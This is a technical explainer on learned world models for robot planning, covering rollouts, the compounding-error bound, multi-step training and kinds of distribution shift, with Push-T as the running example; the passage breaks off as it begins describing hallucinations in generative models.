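# World models on unfamiliar scenes: why multi-step predictions degrade and how to reduce the damage without retraining

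## How a world model predicts several steps ahead

A world model is a learned network that predicts what an agent will observe next if it takes a given action. Researchers train such networks on recorded camera images from a real or simulated robot and the actions the robot took between them. A controller can then compare the predicted outcomes of possible actions before the robot moves. Control engineers have used predictive models to steer machines since the 1960s and 1970s, but they mostly derived the equations by hand, while a world model learns its predictions from data.

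People use the term "world model" loosely. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, a survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), defines a world model by its function, which is to estimate how the world changes over time and, for robots, how it changes in response to the robot's own actions. An object detector is not a world model because it only describes the present. A policy, a network that maps an observation straight to an action, is not one either unless it also predicts what the action will do.

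For example, in Push-T, a standard simulated benchmark, a small blue pusher slides a T-shaped block across a flat canvas. It can push the block but not grip it. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the controller receives one picture of the current scene and one of the goal, and must move both the pusher and the block to where the goal picture shows them. The fixed green T on the canvas marked the target in earlier versions, but in this one it is only a landmark. Every goal lies within 25 simulator steps of the start. Zhou and colleagues made the 18,500 training trajectories by replaying expert demonstrations with varying amounts of noise.

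### The parts

The encoder turns a camera image $o_t$ into a latent state, the list of numbers by which the model represents that image internally:

$$z_t = E(o_t)$$

World models differ in how many numbers they use to represent an image. DINO-WM divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and keeps 384 numbers for each, about 75,000 in total. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) keeps 192 numbers for the whole image.

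The predictor takes a latent state and an action and returns an estimate of the next latent state, with a hat to mark it as a prediction:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$$

On Push-T, one predictor step in both models covers five simulator steps, because neighbouring frames look so alike that the network would learn little from predicting one from the other. Each $a_t$ is therefore a group of five small pushes, and a goal 25 simulator steps away is five predictor steps away. The formula also simplifies the input, since both predictors use up to three past latent states on this task, which lets them pick up speed and momentum. Zhou and colleagues found that DINO-WM reached 76% of Push-T goals with one past frame and 92% with three.

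Training needs no labels beyond the recorded actions. The network predicts $\hat z_{t+1}$, the encoder processes the image that actually came next, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared distance between the prediction and the encoder's output.

Some models also have a decoder, which turns a latent state back into an image, but a planner doesn't need one. DINO-WM has a decoder only so that people can look at the predictions. When Zhou and colleagues also used its reconstruction error to train the predictor, Push-T success fell from 92% to 80%. Decoded images can mislead on unfamiliar scenes because the decoder learned from familiar ones. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for adjusting a world model during use, showed a red block to a model trained on grey ones, and the decoder could draw it grey. The image alone doesn't show whether the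 encoder lost the colour or the decoder drew it incorrectly.

### The rollout

To look more than one step ahead, the model feeds each prediction back in as the next input:

$$\hat z_0 = E(o_0), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f(\hat z_t, a_t)$$

This is a rollout, and the number of steps it covers is its horizon. For a five-step Push-T plan, written out in full:

$$\hat z_5 = f(f(f(f(f(E(o_0), a_0), a_1), a_2), a_3), a_4)$$

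Only the image in the innermost bracket is real, and the model predicts everything after it. A model that starts with three real frames has a slight advantage at first, but by the fourth step all three of its inputs are its own earlier predictions.

DINO-WM and LeWorldModel both train the predictor with teacher forcing, which means that it always receives encodings of real frames during training. In a rollout, it has to predict from its own slightly wrong output from the second step onward. Suppose $\hat z_1$ places the T-shaped block a few pixels too far left. The next prediction starts from the wrong position, and that small error may determine whether the pusher catches the edge of the block and spins it or misses it. This is called compounding error, and on unfamiliar scenes it usually starts from a larger first mistake.

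### Planning with rollouts

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software platform for testing world models, describes two common ways to use a world model to choose actions. Reinforcement learning can use the model to train a policy on many simulated trajectories. Model predictive control uses the model to search for good actions as the agent runs, without a trained policy, so the model's prediction errors directly affect what the agent does next.

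The search needs a score. The planner encodes the goal picture as $z_g = E(o_g)$ and measures how far the end of a rollout lies from it:

$$C = \|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2$$

where $H$ is the horizon. AdaJEPA uses a variant that adds up weighted distances at every step instead of only the last. Either way the cost is a distance between lists of numbers inside the model. A low cost means that the predicted ending resembles the encoded goal, which is only useful if the prediction is roughly right.

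The cross-entropy method is the usual way to search for a cheap sequence. With the settings that Maes and colleagues use for LeWorldModel on Push-T, it goes like this:

1. Draw 300 random action sequences, each five chunks long, from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.
2. Roll out each sequence in the model and compute its cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Move the distribution to the mean and variance of those 30, and draw 300 new sequences from it.

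After 30 rounds, the mean of the distribution becomes the plan. The rounds take 45,000 predictor steps, and every imagined future starts from the same encoded view of the present. The planner searches 9,000 of these futures for the ones that score best, and a sequence can score well because the model is wrong about it. The method may settle on a plan that isn't the best available, and it works poorly in large action spaces. The main alternative is gradient descent on the actions. When the agent carried out the whole plan without replanning, DINO-WM's success rate on Push-T was 28% with gradient descent and 86% with this method.

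Model predictive control limits how far the agent relies on any one rollout. The agent executes only the start of the plan, takes a new image, encodes it and plans again. Each new image replaces a predicted latent state with a measured one, which removes the error that built up during the last rollout. However, a faulty encoder will still encode the new image badly, and a predictor that gets the effect of a push wrong will get it wrong again in the next plan.

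Zhou and colleagues compared executing a whole plan without checking new images with replanning along the way, over 50 trials per task. Replanning raised success from 80% to 98% in a maze and from 74% to 96% in a two-room task with a door. On Push-T, success rose from 86% to 90%, or two more successful trials. Extra time may have contributed to these gains along with the new images, since Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *stable-worldmodel-v1*, an earlier release of the same platform, that the original evaluation set no limit on planning steps.

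Papers also differ in how often the agent observes the scene. The LeWorldModel planner executes all five chunks (25 simulator steps) before it takes a new image. AdaJEPA executes one chunk and then replans, up to 20 times in an episode. Repairs that rely on observations made during an episode can therefore be applied far less often under the LeWorldModel schedule.

### Three families of model

**Predictors over frozen image features.** DINO-WM uses the encoder from DINOv2, an image network already trained on more than a hundred million images. Zhou and colleagues freeze the encoder's weights and train only a predictor of about 19 million parameters on top. Keeping the features patch by patch seems to matter, since a version with DINO's single summary vector per image reached 44% on Push-T, against 90% with patches. But planning is slow. A single plan took 53 seconds on one graphics card,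 even with a lighter search than the one described above.

**Joint-embedding predictive architectures.** Here the encoder and the predictor learn together, by predicting the next latent state, with no pictures to reconstruct. This has an obvious failure mode. If the encoder maps every image to the same list of numbers, the prediction error falls to zero and the model is useless. Researchers call this collapse. LeWorldModel prevents it with a second term in the training loss:

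$$L = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

SIGReg projects a batch of latent states $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions and penalises the model when the values along them stray from a bell curve, so a batch of identical states incurs a large penalty. The penalty's weight $\lambda$ is 0.1. AdaJEPA's base model instead guards against identical states by stopping the training signal from flowing back through the target. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics card in a few hours and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. In the *stable-worldmodel* comparison on ordinary Push-T, LeWorldModel and DINO-WM score about the same, at 94% and 92%. But LeWorldModel's encoder learned only from recordings of the task itself, so it has no broader visual training to draw on when the scene changes.

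**Generative models** render the future as video. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) train a model with 350 million parameters that covers 200 simulated tasks. An encoder and decoder first learn to compress and reconstruct frames. A separate predictor then learns to produce the next latent state from the past frames and the action, starting with random noise and refining it in as few as four small steps. The decoder turns the result into an image. Because the process starts from noise, the same state and action can lead to different predicted futures.

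A person can watch a generative rollout, which is an advantage over a list of 192 numbers. But according to the survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues, a model that predicts pixels may use its capacity on texture and lighting, while a purely latent model plans efficiently but hides the structure needed to judge whether a prediction is physically plausible. Realistic video can also be inaccurate. Zhou and colleagues tested an action-conditioned video model on Push-T and found that it drifted away from the true frames over long rollouts. That model was a 2023 design, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but Hansen and Wang describe the same pattern in modern generative models, whose rollouts stay fluent while they depart from the real dynamics.

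### Familiar and unfamiliar scenes

A world model of any family fits a training distribution, meaning the mix of scenes, states and actions in its recordings. An input is out-of-distribution when it differs from those recordings in a way the model did not learn to handle.

A scene can be unfamiliar to a world model without looking strange to a person. Maes and colleagues retrained DINO-WM on Push-T, and it succeeded 94% of the time when the starts and goals came from expert demonstrations. When the goals came from the trajectories of a random policy, success fell to 12%. The random policy moved the pusher differently, which led to different arrangements of pusher and block. Some of the drop could reflect harder goals instead of worse predictions, and the test doesn't separate the two, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 82 percentage points.

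Hansen and Wang measure unfamiliarity by coverage, which is how densely the training data fill the region around a given state and action. They find that their model's errors concentrate where the data are sparse. By this measure, familiarity comes in degrees. For example, a Push-T model might have thousands of training examples of the pusher nudging the stem of the T in mid-canvas but only a handful with the block jammed in a corner.

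A scene can also resemble the training data of one part of a model but not that of another. DINO-WM's encoder was trained on a huge range of images, while its Push-T predictor was trained on 18,500 trajectories of a single task. In another test, Zhou and colleagues used DINO-WM to gather loose particles into a square, with fewer than half as many particles as in training. Although the whole image was new, the model gathered them better than the alternatives did. The researchers guess that this is because each small patch still looked familiar. Before repairing a model, it therefore helps to check whether the scene's appearance, its physics, or only the combination of familiar things has changed.

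### What counts as "without retraining"

The standard remedy for an unfamiliar setting is to record data there and retrain, but this takes a lot of data. On Push-T, DINO-WM succeeded 8% of the time when trained on 200 trajectories, 48% with 1,000, and 88% with 10,000.

A repair without retraining requires no new dataset or training run. It can edit the image before it reaches the encoder, or correct the predictor's output before the planner uses it, and both leave the trained weights unchanged. Small weight updates during use also qualify, because they need only what the agent observes anyway. After each executed chunk, AdaJEPA compares its prediction with the image that followed and takes one gradient step on the final layers of the encoder and predictor, using the five most recent samples. It restores the original weights when the next episode starts.

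Methods that remember across episodes less clearly avoid retraining. In *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine a fast learner that resets after every episode with a slow one that does not. The slow learner consists of small adapter matrices added to the predictor, and it trains a little after each episode on a growing store of past experience. After a hundred episodes, that store is effectively a dataset. It still seems fair to include the method, since the original weights don't change and nobody has to stop and collect data. JEPA-TTT, which Niu and colleagues compare it with, is harder to include because it keeps fine-tuning the entire predictor on everything it has stored. Hansen and Wang's own remedy for unseen environments counts as retraining because, although it needs only about 50 new trajectories, it collects them specifically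 to fine-tune the model.

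## Working out how a small error grows over a rollout

At every step of a rollout, the predictor makes a new error and also carries forward its earlier errors, enlarged or reduced. A few lines of algebra separate these two effects, which helps show how much of the error on an unfamiliar scene comes from the encoder and how much from the predictor.

### Deriving the recursion

Suppose a planner rolls out several pushes in Push-T. After $h$ steps the real scene has a correct latent state $z_h$, the one that the encoder produces from the real image at that moment. The rollout has its own version, $\hat z_h$. The error is the distance between these two lists of numbers:

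$$e_h = \|\hat z_h - z_h\|$$

Two quantities limit how fast it can grow:

- $\varepsilon$ is a ceiling on the one-step error, the distance by which the predictor misses when it starts from a correct latent state.
- $L$ is a ceiling on stretch. If the predictor receives two different latent states and the same action, its two outputs lie at most $L$ times as far apart as the inputs did. Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz constant.

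If $L$ is 1.2, for example, two versions of the scene that start 0.05 apart can be 0.06 apart one push later. If $L$ is 0.9, they will be at most 0.045 apart.

To get from $e_h$ to $e_{h+1}$, compare the prediction and the truth with a third latent state, $f(z_h, a_h)$, which is what the predictor would output if it started from the correct state. Subtracting it and adding it back changes nothing:

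$$\hat z_{h+1} - z_{h+1} = \big[f(\hat z_h, a_h) - f(z_h, a_h)\big] + \big[f(z_h, a_h) - z_{h+1}\big]$$

The left-hand bracket holds one predictor, one action and two starting points a distance $e_h$ apart, so its length is at most $L e_h$. The right-hand bracket is the miss from a correct start, which is at most $\varepsilon$. The length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the lengths, so

$$e_{h+1} \le L\,e_h + \varepsilon$$

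This is a little more complicated for DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, which use up to three past latent states on Push-T. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) treats the whole stack of past states as the input, so $L$ has to cover the full update, in which the oldest state drops out, the others move up and the new prediction is added at the end.

Applying the recursion step after step gives

$$e_1 \le L e_0 + \varepsilon$$
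$$e_2 \le L^2 e_0 + \varepsilon(1 + L)$$
$$e_3 \le L^3 e_0 + \varepsilon(1 + L + L^2)$$

The sum in brackets is a geometric series, so after $H$ steps

$$e_H \le L^H e_0 + \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

When $L$ is 1, the fraction is undefined and the bound is $e_0 + H\varepsilon$. *SJEPA* (2026), which describes a predictor that combines explicit formulas with a neural network, gives the bound in this form. It also warns that a compact and accurate one-step law can still have an $L$ above 1.

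The numbers in this table are invented to show the sizes involved. They assume ten steps, a one-step error of 0.01 and a starting error of 0.05.

| $L$ | Contribution of the one-step errors | Contribution of the starting error | Total after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.017 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

With the same predictor accuracy, the totals differ by a factor of about seven purely because of $L$, and the gap widens with the horizon. At $L = 0.9$, the one-step errors contribute at most 0.1 however long the rollout, because old errors shrink as new ones are added. At $L = 1.2$, their contribution reaches about 1.9 after 20 steps.

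For robots that push and grip things, $L$ is probably above 1 in most cases. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), which compares step-by-step rollouts with models that predict a distant state directly, argues that this is the norm wherever contact matters. When the Push-T pusher reaches the edge of the block, a difference of a few pixels determines whether the block spins or stays put, and if the jump between the two outcomes is sharp enough, no finite $L$ bounds it. At most other pusher positions the block doesn't move and $L$ could be close to 1, so a single value for the whole task describes neither situation well.

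### Three ways an unfamiliar scene enters the formula

**A wrong starting state raises $e_0$.** The derivation treats the encoder's output as correct, so a rollout that starts from a real image has $e_0 = 0$ by definition, even if the encoder's output is wrong. For a model trained on grey blocks and given an image of a red one, a more useful reference is the latent state that the encoder would produce for the same arrangement with a grey block. The starting error $e_0$ is then the distance between the two encodings. It enters the rollout only once, at the start, and the predictor stretches or shrinks it at every step.

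**Changed physics raises $\varepsilon$.** If the block is heavier than in training, the predictor moves it too far with every push, even when the encoder has read the image perfectly. The predictor repeats this error at each step, so the total error grows faster than it would from a starting error of the same size. With $L = 1$ and ten steps, a starting error of 0.01 stays at 0.01, while a one-step error of 0.01 grows to 0.10. If the heavier block triples the one-step error, the total is 0.30.

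**Drift makes $\varepsilon$ rise along the way.** The predictor is most accurate near its training data, and a rollout that has already gone slightly wrong may contain latent states that no real image would produce. A different way of splitting the error makes this visible. Let $F$ stand for the true dynamics, meaning what the world would really do from a given state:

$$\hat z_{h+1} - z_{h+1} = \big[f(\hat z_h, a_h) - F(\hat z_h, a_h)\big] + \big[F(\hat z_h, a_h) - F(z_h, a_h)\big]$$

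*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves its version of the bound this way. The recursion has the same form, but $L$ now describes how much the real environment amplifies differences. $\varepsilon$ is the predictor's error on the states the rollout visits, including its own faulty outputs, so a low error on real images no longer guarantees a low $\varepsilon$.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the one-step error is 0.01 on familiar states and grows by a tenth of the distance from the true trajectory, so that $\varepsilon_h = 0.01 + 0.1\,e_h$. Put this into the recursion with $L = 1$:

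$$e_{h+1} \le e_h + 0.01 + 0.1\,e_h = 1.1\,e_h + 0.01$$

Drift makes errors grow as if $L$ were 1.1, even though the world itself doesn't stretch them. After ten steps the ceiling on the error is 0.16 instead of 0.10, and with a starting error of 0.05 it is 0.29 instead of 0.15. The three effects are therefore not independent, because an encoder mistake also moves the rollout into states where the predictor is worse. *Stable Motion Primitives via Imitation and Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes the same feedback in robots that learn movements from demonstrations. Errors carry the robot into states that the demonstrations don't cover, where the errors grow further.

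### Why one-step training hides the problem

With teacher forcing, the training loss is the average squared one-step error on real images. It estimates $\varepsilon$ on familiar data but does not measure $L$, so two predictors can reach the same loss and behave very differently in a rollout.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a latent state has only two numbers and the second is zero in every training image. Predictor A always outputs zero for the second number, and predictor B multiplies it by 1.5. Both are exactly right on all the training data, so training favours neither. If an error of 0.01 gets into the second number at the start of a rollout, predictor A removes it at the next step, but predictor B enlarges it to 0.58 after ten steps. A real latent state has hundreds or thousands of numbers and many directions in which real images never vary, and one-step training leaves the predictor's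 behaviour along those directions more or less to chance.

Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, describe the outputs that start this process as "fake" inputs, which could not occur in the environment and which a one-step model is not prepared to process. The effect can be large in image models. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) compares a generative model trained only on clean, true past frames with one trained on partly noised past frames. Past the four-second window used in training, the clean-frame model degraded sharply, and its error stayed about ten times higher than the other model's. Training on noised frames presumably helps because they very roughly resemble the imperfect frames that the model later generates and uses as input.

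### What the bound cannot do

The bound is a worst case. *Latent Generative Solvers for Generalizable Long-Term Physics Simulation* (2026) notes that an $L$ above 1 allows errors to grow geometrically but doesn't mean they will in every rollout. The calculation assumes that each new mistake points in the same direction as the old ones and that the predictor amplifies errors most in that direction. Real mistakes partly cancel. With $L = 1$, ten errors of 0.01 in unrelated directions add up to about 0.03 instead of 0.10. But assuming random cancellation is optimistic, because the planner tends to pick rollouts whose mistakes happen to lower the cost.

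The result also depends on the choice of distance. Asadi and colleagues define $L$ relative to one distance for the inputs and another for the outputs, and different choices give different values for the same predictor. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, for example, take three frames as input, and each update leaves two of the three past latent states unchanged. The plain distance between two input stacks therefore doesn't have to shrink, and $L$ can't fall below 1 even for a predictor that ignores its input, where every error disappears within three steps. For generative models, which can give several futures for the same action, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers a version of the bound in Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance probability has to move to turn one set of predicted futures into another.

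A small distance in latent space doesn't guarantee a good plan. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) tracks LeWorldModel over ten epochs of training. On Push-T, the normalised prediction error fell by 82%. Most of this drop came from the part of the error common to all candidate plans from a given start, which fell by 88%. The part that reflects how outcomes respond to different actions fell by only 22%. A planner mostly needs this second part to be small, because it has to tell its candidates apart. The rank correlation between a plan's predicted cost and its actual physical error rose from 0.056 to 0.188, compared with about 0.6 for costs computed from the encoded real outcomes. A fivefold reduction in $\varepsilon$ may therefore improve planning by much less.

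When the agent takes a new image, the error bound resets to $e_0$, not to zero, because a new image doesn't correct the encoder. With $L = 1.2$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $e_0 = 0.05$, the bound is 0.07 after one step and 0.20 after five. An agent that observes after every step therefore executes only actions chosen for the next step, where the bound is 0.07, but its planner still ranks plans by their predicted end states five steps out, where the bound is 0.20.

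### What measurements of compounding error show

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) measured how error grows in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*. Their models predict short lists of physical quantities, such as joint angles, instead of images, and all were trained with one-step targets. Most of the controlled experiments use artificial linear systems with three state numbers and one action. The researchers can set the poles of such a system, which are the factors by which it multiplies a disturbance at each step if nothing else acts on it. Disturbances die out when the poles are below 1 and grow when they are above 1, so the poles play roughly the part of $L$ for the true dynamics. For each setting, they trained on 100 trajectories of random actions and tested on 100 others. They then ran simulated tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, moving a robot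 arm to a target, stabilising a quadrotor) and used recordings from a real 27-gram quadrotor and a real four-legged robot.

The system's dynamics mattered most. Prediction accuracy fell quickly as the poles approached 1, and above 1 the error grew too fast to plot sensibly. In stable systems the error levelled off after a short horizon, which fits the formula with $L$ below 1. Extra noise raised the error level but did not make it grow faster. Going from 3 to 81 state variables also made little difference to the growth, as long as the magnitude of the dynamics matrix was kept within limits. When the magnitude was allowed to grow with the dimension, the error grew rapidly.

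Lambert and colleagues point out that in most cases the predictions are already useless for control by the time the error levels off. On the linear systems, a model that always predicts zero did about as well as the neural network, which suggests that the curves are flat partly because the system settles down regardless of the model.

Another of their findings is more relevant to unfamiliar scenes. They measured the one-step error at each point along a trajectory, starting from the true state each time. On the simulated robots, this error fell as the controllers brought the robot to its target point. They conclude that accuracy mirrors the distribution of the training data, which may not match the task. A model can therefore be very accurate near the target point but inaccurate at the start of a recovery, when accuracy matters most for control.

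Later work supports the claim that errors don't always grow. In *CFDBench* (2023), a benchmark for learned models of fluid flow, most models that feed their own output back in accumulate severe error, but in the tube-flow problem the error shrinks over time. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which trains a latent world model to fly quadrotors, separates error growth from the difficulty of each prediction by dividing the rollout error at each step by the same model's error when it receives true inputs. This ratio is sometimes below 1 at early steps, which means the rollout is more accurate than predictions from true inputs. At later steps, the latent model accumulated error more slowly than a model that predicts the quadrotor's physical state directly.

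The result on dimension looks less secure for learned latent states. In *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, Bhand and Joshi (2026) estimated how much small latent models stretch the distance between states. They rolled pairs of latent states forward 20 steps, divided each pair's final distance by its initial one, and reported the 95th percentile of this ratio. On Moving-MNIST, a set of videos of drifting handwritten digits, the ratio was 4.96 for a model with 128 latent numbers and 0.91 for one with 16, both without any multi-step training. A ratio of 4.96 over 20 steps is equivalent to growth by a factor of about 1.08 per step. This doesn't contradict Lambert and colleagues, who fixed the dynamics by hand, because here the network learns its own dynamics and has more room to learn unstable ones. The study is small, though, and doesn't justify extrapolating from 128 latent numbers to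 the 75,000 in DINO-WM.

Bhand and Joshi also found that a high stretch can be harmless. On Pendulum, a simple simulated control task, the 20-step stretch never fell below 1, yet the prediction error after 20 steps was already near 0.0001. When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the error can stay small even after stretching. They don't claim that a lower stretch improves planning, and their own planning test on Pendulum suggests the opposite. This fits with *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which showed that $L$ is central to multi-step error and, according to Bhand and Joshi, got its best returns from capping $L$ at an intermediate value. A predictor with a very low $L$ maps different situations to nearly the same outcome, so if the world does stretch differences, the predictor must be wrong from the first step.

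### Training on several steps at once

If one-step training is part of the problem, the obvious response is to train on longer sequences, which researchers do in two different ways.

**Direct prediction** avoids the recursion. Asadi and colleagues train $H$ separate functions, where function number $h$ takes the first state and the first $h$ actions and outputs the state after $h$ steps. No function ever receives another function's output as its starting state. The bound becomes

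$$e_H \le \Lambda_H\,e_0 + \delta_H$$

where $\delta_H$ is the error of function number $H$ on a correct start and $\Lambda_H$ is its stretch. The sum over repeated one-step errors has gone, but the starting error is still there. In the invented example with $L = 1.2$, direct prediction has the lower ceiling if it misses by less than 0.26 at ten steps. At $L = 0.9$ it would have to miss by less than 0.065.

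Whether that is achievable depends on how much harder the ten-step function is to learn. Training takes about $H$ times as much computation, although Asadi and colleagues found that total running time less than doubled. They tested horizons of up to eight steps on the simple control tasks Cart Pole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander. Averaged over 100 runs, the multi-step model matched or beat the one-step model on all three tasks when used to estimate state values.

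Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, worked out the trade-off between rolling out a one-step model and predicting several steps ahead directly, exactly for stable linear systems. If the model sees the full state and has the right form, the rolled-out one-step model has the lowest error as the data grow, because the direct model has many more parameters to estimate. If the model sees only part of the state but assumes that it sees everything, direct prediction can be much more accurate. Predicting from camera images is closer to the second case, since a single image doesn't show speed, and DINO-WM's large gain from using three past frames on Push-T suggests that hidden quantities matter there. But extra frames remove part of the reason to prefer direct prediction, and the proofs cover only linear models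 that use just the latest observation.

**A multi-step loss** keeps the one-step model and changes what training penalises. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, roll the model out during training and add up the errors along the way:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{H} \alpha_j\,\|\hat s_{t+j} - s_{t+j}\|^2$$

Here $s$ is the state, $\hat s$ is the rollout's prediction and the weights $\alpha_j$ sum to 1. Training passes gradients through the whole chain of predictions, so it accounts for how a change in one step affects the later ones. An older and simpler variant only adds the model's own predictions to the training inputs and keeps the true next state as the target. At run time the recursion still applies, but training can now lower $L$ as well as $\varepsilon$, and can trade a slightly larger first-step error for a smaller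 $L$. In the two-number example above, the loss would now penalize predictor B's factor of 1.5, provided its training rollouts produced some error in the second number.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found this trade-off when he rebuilt a published model of a walking robot. He trained one copy on true inputs and another on its own rollouts. At 368 steps, far beyond the eight-step rollouts used to train the second copy, the first copy's error was 5.9 times as large, and it was worse on all ten held-out recordings. At a single step on short windows, the first copy was slightly more accurate. The data come from one robot with one gait. Even so, the result limits how far the conclusion of Lambert and colleagues, that the dynamics matter more than training choices, can be applied, because they compared different one-step models and never tested training on rollouts.

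The gain is similar on Push-T. *How Many Candidates Does a One-Step World Model Need?* (2026) uses a version of the task with a hidden centre of gravity to test models that generate several candidate next states. Training on four steps of the model's own output cut the error at 16 steps from 43.7 to 29.3 pixels, and the resulting model beat a one-step model trained for one and a half times as long. In a separate ablation, on a task with bouncing shapes, feeding back true frames for the same number of updates changed nothing. This suggests that the benefit comes from the imperfect inputs and not from extra training.

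However, better predictions have not reliably led to better control. Benechehab and colleagues found clear gains in multi-step accuracy on most of their eight datasets when the observations were noisy. But when they used the models to train a controller for a cart and pole, returns rose only marginally without noise and at best marginally with it. Optimisation may be part of the difficulty. Even in their simplest linear example, the multi-step loss created extra points where training can get stuck. Weighting all horizons equally, as most earlier work did, was also rarely the best choice.

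Several recent image-based models train this way. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a rollout loss to the one-step loss, and *AR Forcing* (2026) trains a navigation model on its own predicted frames. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces LeWorldModel's one-step loss with a rollout loss and adds a second objective, which teaches the model whether a state is reachable within a given number of steps. Success on Wall, a navigation task, rose from 52.8% to 83.6%, while success on Push-T was already near its limit. Because both changes were made together, it's unclear how much the rollout loss contributed.

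All of these methods still learn from rollouts that begin in training scenes. A model trained on grey blocks becomes robust to its own errors with them, and its $L$ and $\varepsilon$ are low in the region around those rollouts. A red block can start the rollout outside that region, where training has fixed neither number. A heavier block is worse in one respect, because the model has learned to reproduce a lighter block's movement over several steps instead of one. Direct prediction also needs examples of whole action sequences to train function number $H$, and a planner that samples sequences at random will propose many that no demonstration contains. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists the main remedies for compounding error and concludes that none of them eliminates it. Changing the training loss also requires a new training run, so someone with a frozen model can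 use the difference between one-step and multi-step training only to choose among released models.

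## Identifying which kind of unfamiliarity the model faces

A repair that works for one kind of unfamiliar scene can be useless for another. Recoloring a red Push-T block grey may help an encoder trained only on grey blocks, but it doesn't help the model predict how a heavier block moves. The table sorts common changes by which part of the model fails first and which term of the error recursion, $e_{h+1} \le L\,e_h + \varepsilon$, grows as a result. Real scenes often combine several changes.

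| What changed | Example | Fails first | Term that grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Red block, dim light, blurred frame, patterned canvas, tilted camera | Encoder | $e_0$ |
| Unfamiliar object | A cup standing on the canvas | Encoder, then the predictor if the pusher hits it | $e_0$, then $\varepsilon$ |
| New shape or layout | An L-shaped block, a maze with moved walls | Encoder and predictor together | $e_0$ and $\varepsilon$ |
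| Dynamics | A heavier block, a stickier canvas | Predictor | $\varepsilon$ |
| Unseen combination | The pusher moving away from the block where demonstrators always approached it | Predictor, sometimes the encoder | $\varepsilon$ |

### Changes to the picture

Changes in colour, lighting or background don't affect the physics, so an ideal encoder would return the same latent state as before. Blur doesn't affect the physics either, but it destroys information, because no encoder can recover the exact edge of a block from a frame in which that edge is smeared over several pixels.

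Camera changes are harder to classify. *Structured 4D Latent Predictive Model for Robot Planning* (2026) tests a robot planner with the camera turned by 5 and 10 degrees, alongside dimmer light, pixel noise and a new background colour. The physics stays the same in all these tests. But a Push-T predictor has learned that a push to the right moves the pusher to the right in the image, and after a 10-degree turn every push also moves it sideways by about 17% of the push's length. So $\varepsilon$ rises as well as $e_0$, and it would rise even if the encoder located everything correctly. That paper's planner builds an explicit 3D representation of the scene, which gives it some protection, and its success rate stayed high.

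*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) tested DINO-WM in a simple maze with a changed background. The planner failed to reach the goal, even though the agent moved exactly as it had in training. The paper blames "slow features", the parts of the image that barely change from frame to frame. These are easy to predict, so a loss that rewards prediction also rewards encoding them. DINO-WM's own training loss can't have caused this bias in its encoder, which is frozen, but the pretrained features already have it. In a maze image, the direction of greatest variation in those features mainly encoded the background and layout, not what the agent controls.

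An unfamiliar object is at first only a visual change. A cup in the corner of the Push-T canvas is a problem only for the encoder until the pusher touches it. After that, the predictor has to model whether the cup slides or tips over, and no Push-T recording shows a cup being pushed.

### Changes to what actions do

Shape changes belong partly here. Wang and colleagues replaced the T-shaped block with other shapes and replayed the original pushes, and the pusher often missed the new object. A new shape changes where contact happens as well as what the block looks like. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of world model on altered versions of Push-T. All three failed when the shape changed, including the two that coped well with new object colours. Moving the walls of a maze causes the same trouble, since the predictor may predict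 that the agent passes through a wall that wasn't there in training.

Pure dynamics shifts can be invisible. In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026), a robot pushes a box forward with its closed gripper, and the box normally slides straight ahead. A hidden weight then moves the box's centre of mass to the right, so the same push should also turn it, but the camera image stays identical. No check on the image can reveal this before the robot touches the box. In a second variant, a cloth under half of the track makes one side drag. The cloth is visible, but a model that was not trained on scenes with cloth cannot infer the extra friction from its appearance. In both cases the model still predicts the gripper's free motion correctly, and $\varepsilon$ rises only during contact.

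### Where a generative model goes wrong

The classification so far is based on what changed in the world. Hansen and Wang instead classify failures by the stage of the model where they arise. To do this they needed control over the training data, so they built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 trajectories (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated tasks that include walking, robot-arm manipulation, mazes and arcade games. The recordings mix random actions, expert policies with and without added noise, and people playing with a keyboard. Hansen and Wang kept ten of the tasks out of the main training run to serve as unseen environments.

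The 350-million-parameter model trains on the other 200 tasks. Its encoder and decoder (about 100 million parameters) stay frozen while the predictor learns. The researchers define a hallucination as any output that looks plausible but doesn't match reality, and find three kinds.

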